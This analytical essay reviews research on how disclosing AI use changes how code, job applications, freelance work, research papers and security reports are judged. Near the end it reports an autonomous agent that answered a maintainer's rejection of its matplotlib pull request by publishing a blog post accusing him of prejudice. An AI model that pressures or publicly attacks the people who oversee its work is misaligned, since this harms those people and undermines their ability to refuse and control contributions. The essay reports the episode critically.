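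Even if we knew whether agent code lasts longer, we could infer little about bias. Developers modify code to add features as well as to repair it, and a line may survive because it is good or because nobody uses it. If agent code does last longer, that may be because maintainers held it to a higher standard or because developers gave agents simpler jobs.

### Different work under each label

Repository records almost never contain the same work with and without an AI label. Researchers can match pull requests on project, size and type of task, but they can't see how difficult the task was, how carefully someone checked the code beforehand, or whether the maintainer had already agreed to the change. The unlabelled group also contains undisclosed AI work. If reviewers penalise the label, the records can understate or overstate the penalty, depending on how the labelled and unlabelled groups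 differ.

He et al. came closest to holding the contributor constant, by comparing labelled and unlabelled pull requests from the same developer and adjusting for the month and the size of the change. Labelled pull requests were 0.6 percentage points more likely to be merged, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also received slightly more comments and, after the company set its AI productivity target in June 2025, took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. That delay resembles the longer viewing times that Khojah et al. measured.

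This is some evidence against a large penalty at that company, which had promised to double the number of merged pull requests with AI and so had a reason to welcome labelled work. But the same developer may give an agent the routine tasks and do the awkward ones themselves, or use it for larger changes that reviewers find harder to accept. The researchers also didn't control how the label was applied. If it went mainly to safer changes, equal merge rates could hide a penalty.

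## Hiring, pay and clients

A maintainer mainly decides whether to merge a change, while an employer or client also decides whom to hire, what to pay and whether to offer more work. Learning that someone used AI could change one of these decisions without changing the others.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers can compare a worker who discloses AI use with one who did not use AI, one who hid it until somebody found out, or an AI system working alone. Most experiments make the first comparison. But a freelancer who has already used AI can only disclose it or hide it, and has to weigh the penalty for disclosing against the risk of being found out.

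### Trust and perceived competence

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen preregistered experiments on whether people and organizations are trusted less after they disclose using AI. Those disclosing included professors, supervisors and investment funds, and the tasks included communication, data analysis and art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part and trust fell consistently.

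A vendor's blog post, *AI transparency with customers*, reports that when AI use was disclosed, trust fell by 18% among investors judging an advertiser and by 20% among graphic designers' clients. These figures are second-hand, and a 20% fall in trust does not mean that 20% of clients would reject the work.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded, when it was mandatory, and when people knew about the AI use beforehand. Butler and colleagues note that the penalty persisted even when the person had supposedly used AI only for proofreading.

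Later experiments on related questions have had mixed results. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites studies of news and credibility that found similar penalties, and an advertising study that found effects in both directions. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust and subscriptions, although readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. This only partly replicates the penalty, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a small effect from the one-line disclosure.

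People choosing a doctor reacted much as Schilke and Reimann would predict. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which is some evidence against the idea that the penalty will fade as a generation more used to AI takes over.

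*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) studied judgements of laziness and competence. Its four preregistered experiments had more than 4,400 participants in total, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used it.

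The second experiment suggests that these fears were justified. Reif and colleagues asked 1,215 people to rate hypothetical employees who had received help from AI, help from a person, or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference across 384 versions of the description. Help from a colleague also reduces an employee's work, so the penalty cannot come simply from having had help.

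These participants read short descriptions of strangers. An employer who has worked with someone for years has much better evidence of whether that person is lazy, and Reif told Dolan the penalty might be weaker in such a relationship.

People can think less of a worker for using AI without thinking less of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers thought writers labelled as using AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. Acar and colleagues found the same pattern with code. How harshly people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised others far less for using AI to write code or organise schedules than for using it on social tasks.

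### Choosing whom to hire

In their third experiment, Reif and colleagues tested whether these judgements affect hiring. First, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed, so rejecting the better candidate out of dislike for AI would cost them money.

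Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who did not use it, while managers who used it frequently were more likely to choose the candidate who used it daily. The managers may have preferred people like themselves, or they may have disagreed about whether AI users would do better. Either way, the effect of disclosing AI use in a job application would depend on who reads it.

In the fourth experiment, 1,006 participants considered candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to see candidates who did as lazy, and this lowered their ratings of those candidates' suitability, especially for manual tasks. For digital tasks, however, participants considered AI users slightly better suited than non-users. This fits the null result for hiring recommendations at Microsoft,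 where the job was software engineering and nearly everyone used AI.

None of these managers saw a work sample. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave recruiters the same job applications with different information about AI use. They first asked 137 students in the Netherlands to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and gave a randomly chosen group access to ChatGPT. Recruiters at these companies, who did not know who had used it, rated the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, but were no more likely to invite those students to interview. ChatGPT had mostly improved the generic parts of the letters, while the recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's motivation.

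In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of these letters. According to the registered plan, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (2024), each recruiter read five letters drawn at random from a set of twelve, all for the same job. Some recruiters knew which letters the students had written with AI, others knew only that AI had helped with some of them, and a control group received no information about AI use.

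On average, recruiters who knew which letters involved AI did not rate the letters differently from those who knew only that some did. But they rated high-quality letters written without AI more favourably, and were more likely to invite the writers to the next stage. Their ratings of low- and medium-quality letters did not differ systematically. The label therefore seems mainly to have helped applicants who wrote good letters without AI. If a company has only a few interview places, though, favouring these applicants reduces the others' chances.

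The bonus may be reasonable, because a good letter, like a good code snippet, is better evidence of ability if its author worked without AI. Recruiters in this research needed the disclosure because they could identify the letters involving AI no better than chance. The finding is also uncertain. If the twelve letters were split evenly across three levels of quality and between writing with and without AI, only two would have been high-quality letters written without AI, and recruiters may have liked something else about those two.

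Innovation Growth Lab's *The Impact of AI Usage on Recruitment Judgment* describes a planned experiment in which researchers vary both whether AI helped write an application and whether recruiters believe it did. This could more cleanly separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the letter's quality.

The largest body of field data on AI-written applications does not measure the effect of disclosure. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the launch of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs. Among eligible users, 64.6% tried the tool at least once, and freelancers used it for 16.8% of all cover letters. Access to the tool improved how well letters were tailored to the job by 0.16 standard deviations, and there was suggestive evidence that it helped people get replies. But clients could not see who had used the tool,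 and a visible label might have reduced or removed the benefit to applicants.

### When workers know that AI use is visible

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American workers on the freelance platform Upwork to categorise images, and varied whether their use of AI was visible to an evaluator. The workers gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's evaluation would help decide which 30% of workers received an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this in advance.

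Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so they had little to gain from appearing independent. Telling workers that the specialist knew their strong record on the platform did not help.

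Their fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others and gave them a financial incentive to favour whoever would be most accurate in the second job. These evaluators penalised workers slightly more for using the AI's recommendations three more times than for giving one wrong answer.

That looks like bias, because the AI would be available in the second job too. But frequent switching could be a sign of weaker judgement, since a worker whose first guesses are poor will disagree with the AI more often and so have more chances to switch. Willingness to take good advice, however, should help in the second job. The evaluators' ratings alone do not show which of these should have mattered more.

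Almog's experiment also shows a problem with comparing disclosed and undisclosed work in the field. Workers who expect others to see their AI use may use less AI and produce worse work. Disclosed work could then be accepted less often because the disclosure requirement lowered its quality, even if no client penalised the label. Experiments that attach different labels to finished work avoid this problem, but they don't measure this effect on quality.

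### Paying workers who used AI

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments on whether people pay workers less for using AI. Pay was hypothetical in the first nine. In the other two, participants decided on real bonuses for gig workers, and the researchers assigned the AI labels at random. Participants reduced pay for AI users whether the pay was hypothetical or real. The expanded version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 experiments with 4,956 participants and reports that the effect holds across different kinds of work and different perceptions of its quality.

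Help from another person raised pay, whereas help from AI lowered it. This is hard to explain if participants cared only about how much work the employee had personally done. They may have paid more so that some of the money would go to the human helper, but that would not explain why they paid less when the employee used AI.

Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived effort and to what they call agency, meaning how far the worker is the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. A designer who develops a concept and uses AI to prepare the files should therefore fare better than one who asks AI for the concept. Employment contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty. This matters for freelance work because a client who has agreed to a fixed fee has less room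 to act on a lower opinion of the worker than someone deciding on a bonus.

Some people will give up their own money to reduce an AI user's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people to count emojis in five pictures, and gave some of them access to correct answers from a language model. They then gave 491 other people, chosen to represent the British population, 40 pence each. These people could spend the money to reduce a worker's £1 bonus by five pence for every penny spent, but gained nothing by doing so. Each made decisions about 13 workers, and the researchers carried out one of those decisions, chosen at random.

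Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model on all five pictures. They destroyed more when a worker had used it more often. All of these workers had answered every question correctly, so participants were not punishing poor results.

The 36% does not measure the AI penalty alone, because people in such games sometimes destroy the earnings of workers who have done nothing unusual. Participants also saw workers with every level of AI use, which drew attention to the differences. They were bystanders, who may think it unfair that one worker earned the same bonus with much less effort. A client who needs emojis counted may be glad to get the right answer quickly.

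A client could also pay less for AI-assisted work without being biased against AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when clients and freelancers use the same tools, the price comes to be based on the shorter working time. A client who learns that a job took one hour instead of five may offer less because other freelancers could do it as quickly. In an experiment, the lower offer would look like a penalty for disclosing AI use, even though the client was using the disclosure to estimate costs.

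### Disclosure compared with exposure

Schilke and Reimann also write, in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, that being exposed later for using AI appears to erode trust even more than disclosing it. So disclosure can look harmful compared with not using AI and still be better than having a client find out.

Whether a freelancer who has used AI gains by disclosing it depends on the chance of exposure. Let *D* be the trust lost through disclosure, *E* the trust lost through exposure, and *q* the chance that the client finds out. Silence costs more on average only if

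*q* × *E* > *D*

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20 points and being found out lowers it by 30. Staying silent then lowers trust more, on average, only if the chance of being found out is above two in three. People may therefore stay silent even though being found out is worse than disclosing. This calculation leaves aside honesty and any contract that requires disclosure.

Freelancers may overestimate how often clients notice AI use. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed and surveyed freelancers and surveyed 145 clients. Among the freelancers, 63.5% thought clients could recognise AI use most of the time. The clients rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, just above the midpoint, and the platforms gave them no tools for detecting AI use. Some freelancers took a client's silence as approval, though the client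 may not have noticed.

Niszczota and Grützner's experiment also offers evidence on whether people believe what workers report. Participants saw how often some workers had actually used the model, but saw only the other workers' own reports. They punished workers who reported no use more than workers who verifiably had not used it. At high levels of use, however, they punished observed use more than admitted use, perhaps because admitting it earned some credit for honesty. No workers were caught hiding their use, because those whose use was visible had known from the start that it would be.

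The distrust of workers who denied using AI may have affected other experiments too. If some reviewers in the Microsoft experiment doubted the statement that no AI was used, they may have marked down authors with either label. The difference between the labels would then understate the penalty for using AI, compared with an author known to have worked without it.

### A person with AI and AI alone

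Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an AI agent working alone more than a person who did the same task and disclosed using AI. In Butler and colleagues' summary of the argument, shared authorship makes it unclear who was responsible for the work.

People also rate work attributed to AI alone lower than work attributed to a person in some comparisons. In *Me vs. the machine?*, researchers showed participants advice written by ChatGPT, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from another online worker. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

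Schilke and Reimann measured trust in whoever did the work, while the advice experiment measured opinions of the work itself, so it would be a mistake to combine the two results into a ranking with people first, AI second and people using AI last. A client might think less of a copywriter who uses AI but still prefer the copywriter's text to a chatbot's, because the copywriter has checked it.

The comparisons also involve different losses. A person who discloses AI use can lose credit for effort and skill. Someone whose client discovers undisclosed AI use can also lose a reputation for honesty. An AI working alone has neither to lose, but it cannot take responsibility for mistakes, and many of the code reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues cared about that responsibility. A penalty or remedy found in one comparison therefore may not apply to another. For example, keeping creative control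 may protect a worker's pay, but it would not help a freelancer who had promised not to use AI.

### Accepting finished work

The evidence on clients is indirect. No published experiment appears to have given real clients the same commissioned work with and without an AI disclosure and recorded whether they accepted it. No published field data appear to compare how many contracts freelancers win with and without disclosing AI use.

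Experiments on creative writing are closer to the acceptance of contributed work than studies of trust are, because participants judge a finished product. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped write it. A magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, gives the average drop as 6.2%, or 0.24 standard deviations, across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the experiments, and none of the researchers' attempts to remove it worked.

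If clients accepted everything above a fixed standard and normally accepted 80% of deliveries, a drop of 0.24 standard deviations would lower the acceptance rate to about 73%. This is probably too pessimistic for most technical work. The penalty in these experiments came from readers seeing the work as less authentic, and readers of fiction often care whether a person meant what they wrote. A client who orders a spreadsheet can check whether the formulas are right. The recent label experiments on code found no significant effect on how reviewers treated the code itself, and Reif and colleagues found that the hiring penalty disappeared for digital tasks.

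An AI label should matter less to a client at delivery than at hiring. Before hiring, the client has to guess at the quality of work that does not exist yet, and can easily pick another applicant. At delivery, the client can inspect the work, and rejecting it may mean a dispute and a missed deadline.

Breaking the client's rules could have the opposite effect. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, 78% of clients said they would permit AI use, but 14% discouraged it entirely and 26% expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked. Clients and freelancers also disagreed about what counts as minor use. For example, clients always considered generating ideas a major task, while many freelancers considered early brainstorming minor. A client who rejects good work because the freelancer broke an agreed rule is enforcing the agreement, and an experiment whose participants set no such rule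 would not measure this.

Freelancers in the same research thought a client who objected to AI use could end the contract or demand a refund, and most said they would accept either outcome. But none described an actual conflict with a client over AI, possibly because clients rarely reject work for this reason or rarely find out that AI was used.

Clients who dislike AI use can also accept the work but withhold a bonus, offer less next time or hire someone else. The evidence for lower pay is stronger than any evidence for rejection, since Kim and colleagues found lower pay when real money was involved. Disclosure could therefore reduce a freelancer's income even if their acceptance rate stayed high.

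## Research papers and security reports

Clients and maintainers can often test the work they receive. Reviewers of a research paper mostly have to judge it by reading it, so their opinion of the person or AI that wrote it can affect their judgment more. People who receive security reports can usually check them more directly, by trying to reproduce the flaw.

### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

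In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators tested whether a paper produced entirely by AI could pass peer review. Their system, the AI Scientist, proposes a research idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's reviewers judged 43 submissions in total.

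The workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet agreed whether fully AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record.

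The workshop never formally accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers skipped the meta-review, at which they could still have rejected it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

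The team also picked three of about 40 ideas that the system had generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the code or the text. One acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence of how often such papers would pass, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, three ordinary papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

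### What partial disclosure does

Telling reviewers that some papers may be AI-generated makes them slightly suspicious of every submission. Suppose reviewers would take one point off a paper labelled as AI-generated, and proportionally less if they were unsure. With three AI papers among 43, any given paper has a 7% chance of being AI-generated, so each would lose about 0.07 points. Human and AI papers would lose the same amount, so the ranking would not change.

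The ranking changes if reviewers think they can tell the papers apart. A reviewer who is 50% sure that AI wrote a paper would take off half a point, whether or not the guess was right. The option to decline could have the opposite effect, because the reviewers most hostile to AI research could choose not to review it. The warning may also have made everyone read more carefully.

To measure these effects, other reviewers would have had to judge the same papers with a clear AI label or with no warning. The scores are therefore better evidence of how good the paper looked than of how reviewers treat disclosed AI work. Sakana AI wants AI-generated papers to be labelled eventually, but asks whether reviewers should first judge the science on its merits, to avoid bias against it.

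### How many authors declare AI use

Journals and conferences usually rely on authors to declare AI use, and the share who do varies widely. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, searched 164,000 published papers for declarations. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports figures from two groups of medical journals that ask every author about AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined papers from ICLR and EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

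| Papers | Period | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers studied by He and Bu | First quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Submissions to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR | 2026 | 64% |

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that about 70% of the journals He and Bu analysed had a policy on AI, so a lack of rules does not fully explain the low disclosure rate in their sample.

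Text analysis suggests that many more authors use AI than declare it. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran detection software on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer research journals. The software flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms can explain very little of the rise. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, notes that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it.

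Detectors also miss a lot of declared use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), detection software was flagging 11.2% of one JAMA Network journal's papers by March 2025, but it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had declared using a language model. Some of those authors may have used AI too lightly for the software to detect.

Declarations often contain little detail about what the AI did. Of the statements in ICLR 2026 submissions, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 16.1% mentioned code. Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement in 95 submissions, which suggests that some authors copied standard text to satisfy the rule.

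ICLR made the statement on AI use compulsory for 2027. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions and found none in which the authors reported using no AI. In 24 of the submissions, AI had done some of the research largely on its own. Reviewers at a conference like this learn almost nothing from a declaration of AI use alone, and would have to react to the kind of use instead.

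### Whether declared papers fare worse

At the JAMA Network journals, authors declared AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before peer review than in those that were accepted or sent back for revision. This could be a penalty for disclosure, but authors who declared AI use also came more often from countries where English is not an official language, and declarations were more common in letters and opinion pieces than in original research.

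The cancer journals give another reason for doubt. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI-generated text had a substantially higher rejection rate before peer review, wherever the authors worked. Most authors who used AI had not disclosed it, so editors were usually not reacting to a declaration. They may have recognised the style, or the manuscripts may have been weaker. Either explanation could also account for some of the JAMA pattern.

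*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found no association in the BMJ data between disclosure of AI use and a journal's overall acceptance rate. Authors were about as likely to declare AI use at selective journals as at less selective ones. This finding does not show whether disclosure affects a manuscript's chances of acceptance, because it does not refer to the acceptance rate of the manuscripts that declared AI use.

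Reviewers' scores also vary with detected AI text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when the papers contained detected AI text, but not strong ones. Reviewers may be less forgiving of a poor paper when they suspect AI, or the weak papers with AI text may have been worse than those without it.

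### Labels on the same academic text

The experiment closest to a label test on academic manuscripts used German theses. Fiedler and Döpke gave evaluators identical texts labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and the evaluators systematically favoured those labelled human-written, even when the label was false. This account comes from *Accepted with Minor Revisions* by Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), who also ran a mock conference. Their reviewers accepted AI-generated and human-written abstracts at similar rates after people had edited them. The reviewers did not know where each abstract had come from, so the result is evidence about how the abstracts compared in quality, not about the effect of a label.

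Readers in *LLM or Human?* reacted more favourably to disclosure. The researchers recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise and showed them abstracts written by people, edited by a language model or generated by one. About half of the readers knew the true source of each abstract. The others had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as they would be by chance.

Knowing the source did not lower readers' average trust in any of the three kinds of abstract. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust rose from 0.38 to 0.78 for human-written abstracts and from 0.28 to 0.83 for edited ones, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 for generated ones. These differences are uncertain because there were so few readers. If they are real, disclosure could still hurt a fully AI-generated paper competing for limited places, because only its rivals would gain trust.

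Leysen and colleagues report that nobody has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They tested AI reviewers instead, which matters in its own right because conferences have begun to use AI in reviewing. They had six AI models review versions of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions that differed only in the AI-use statement.

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The results rule out an average penalty of more than 0.21 points on the 10-point scale. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision significantly lowered the ratings given by three of the six models, and a statement that AI had done everything did so for all six. That last statement was also the only one describing AI use in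 which the authors did not take responsibility for the content, so the models may have been reacting partly to that.

Even small average penalties could change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time from no AI to an AI agent. The models with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers after this change than when they reviewed the same version again. Many papers are so close to the cutoff that losing one level on the rating form is enough for rejection.

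Leysen and colleagues consider this penalty a bias, because the models lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. They accept that a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments run by an AI, but argue that this doubt should lead to closer checking. That is hard for a reviewer who has only the paper. If agents' experiments do contain more hidden errors, such a reviewer could reasonably use the statement as evidence.

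### AI-written reports to curl

curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019, the project paid bounties to people who reported security flaws in it. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, complained in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that worthless AI-written reports were exhausting the maintainers. In a later talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described reports that invented function names or treated ordinary uses of common C functions as dangerous. They were often long and elaborate, and maintainers had to check each claim by hand. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid.

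In May 2025, Stenberg announced on LinkedIn that everyone reporting a flaw would have to state whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions to check that they understood the problem. The project did not reject AI-assisted reports outright, but reporters who disclosed their AI use would face more scrutiny than those who hid it.

The project's next measures applied to everyone. It stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, and Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty* quotes its new policy of not helping researchers get rewards from other sources. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted the maintainers' time with bad reports. Stenberg's complaints went beyond AI. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, he accused many reporters of bad faith, saying they exaggerated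 whatever they found and rarely helped to improve curl.

Meanwhile, the maintainers continued to act on good AI-assisted reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Many of the corrections fixed ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, so this number can't be combined with the share of valid security reports to calculate the success rate of AI-assisted reports. But it shows that AI involvement did not stop these maintainers from accepting a report once they could see that the problem was real.

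### Why verification matters

A good security report makes a narrow claim about particular code. Maintainers can check that the function it names exists, run the reporter's example and see whether the program crashes or leaks data. If it does, the flaw is real whether a person or an AI found it.

Reviewers have no comparable test for most papers. They must judge whether the idea is new and important, and they seldom rerun the experiments. After the AI Scientist's successful paper was reviewed, Yamada and colleagues inspected its code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. Reviewers also disagree about human work. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same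 882 submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

In the terms of Bohren and colleagues' model, a working demonstration of a flaw is a very precise signal of quality, so an AI label should have little effect on whether reviewers accept the security report. A paper is a much noisier signal, unless its main result is something like a computer-checked proof.

However, this protects a report only if someone checks it. Suppose a valid report is worth 20 hours of the maintainers' time and any report takes two hours to check. Checking is worthwhile if the report has more than a 10% chance of being valid. If maintainers think unlabelled reports have a 15% chance and AI-labelled ones a 5% chance, they will check the first kind and ignore the second. But if each report includes a test that reduces checking time to six minutes, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and both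 kinds are worth checking.

Even after reproducing a bug, maintainers must judge whether an attacker could use it and how serious it is. An AI label could influence that judgement, or how patiently they question the reporter. No published experiment appears to have sent maintainers the same security reports with and without an AI label, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

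## Disclosure rules and who discloses

Many projects besides curl now make contributors say whether they used AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub for written rules about AI and found them in 245, or about one in eight. They added the rules of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281 policies.

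Most of these rules are new. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, drawn from 10,000 projects. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half.

### What projects require

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI use in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is required by 48.8% and explicitly not required by 4.6%, and the rest don't mention it. Hora and Robbes found similar figures in their earlier study of 118 policies, where 78% allowed AI and 51% required disclosure. The figures show no sign that projects are becoming stricter, but the two studies categorized policies differently, so a change of a few points means little.

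Permission usually depends on a person being closely involved. In 67.3% of the policies, contributors must understand, review or test what the AI wrote, or meet a similar condition. Only three of the 281 explicitly allow full automation. The 83.3% figure therefore mostly reflects attitudes to AI-assisted work. A project that welcomes such work may still close every agent-authored pull request.

The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, have one of the strictest rules and accept no AI-generated code or text. Contributors to Keras, a machine-learning library, must say in the pull request description if they used a coding agent, and the human author is responsible for the code. Contributors to RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, must name any AI tool they used and say how much of the work it assisted, in both the pull request description and the commit messages.

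Few projects ask for the extent of AI use. Hora and colleagues recorded 122 requirements about what to disclose, of which 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool and 16 for the extent of use. Hora and Robbes point out that some projects want disclosure only when AI use was "significant" or "meaningful". Two honest contributors who used AI in the same way could therefore differ on whether to disclose it.

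Projects also disagree about the lines that AI tools add to commit messages to credit themselves. Apache Kafka, a data-processing system, requires a line crediting the AI. The maintainers of requests, a popular Python library, allow AI use but tell contributors to remove AI co-author lines and take ownership of the code. If a commit to requests has no such line, the contributor may have used AI and removed the line as the rules require.

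In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found that projects use these rules to protect maintainers' limited time, keep someone accountable, preserve opportunities for newcomers to learn, and address legal and quality concerns. RedMonk's *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) maps the policies of 70 organisations and groups their main concerns under quality, copyright and ethics. Better AI code would ease concerns about quality, but it would not settle who owns the code or help beginners learn.

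### Rejection by rule and by judgement

When a maintainer closes a pull request because the project bans AI, the closure is part of the label effect, since the project might have merged the same patch without the label. But it is not evidence that reviewers underrate AI code, because the maintainer did not judge the code.

Written bans probably have little effect on overall acceptance rates. Hora and colleagues found 42 bans on AI code among the 2,036 projects and organisations they examined, or about 2%. If AI-written pull requests were spread evenly across these projects and 60% would otherwise be merged, perfectly enforced bans would lower the merge rate by about one percentage point. Unwritten bans, and rules against agents or first-time contributors who use AI, would lower it further.

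The reasons maintainers give for closing pull requests often don't show whether they were applying a rule or judging the work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* classifies the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing requests as low-quality AI work. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases and said only that the work looked AI-generated in another 117. In 439 cases they gave no reason, although two projects account for 339 of those. They also raised many objections to the changes themselves, for example that a change was pointless (92 cases) or did not fix the problem (64).

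Some contributors breached the AI policy by using AI where the project bans it, and others by not disclosing their use where the project allows it. In the second case, the maintainer was enforcing disclosure, and a contributor who had disclosed might have got a review.

The matplotlib case that Sabău mentions shows how a contribution can be rejected under a rule before anyone assesses the code. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement for an issue that the maintainers had labelled "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw from the account's website that MJ Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating autonomous agents. He closed the pull request because only people were allowed to take the issue, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* also reports.

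The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Vibeish's *AI Agent Writes Hit Piece on Matplotlib Maintainer, Actually Posts It*, the agent complained that the project had rejected its code without finding anything wrong with it.

Shambaugh replied that speed was only one of the project's goals. The maintainers also cared about the burden of reviewing, trust and the health of their community, and they set aside easy issues so that new programmers could learn. The project required a person to be involved in every contribution, and Shambaugh held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. Shambaugh also argued that people need to check much of matplotlib's work because its charts are made for people to look at, but acknowledged that many maintenance tasks don't affect how the charts look.

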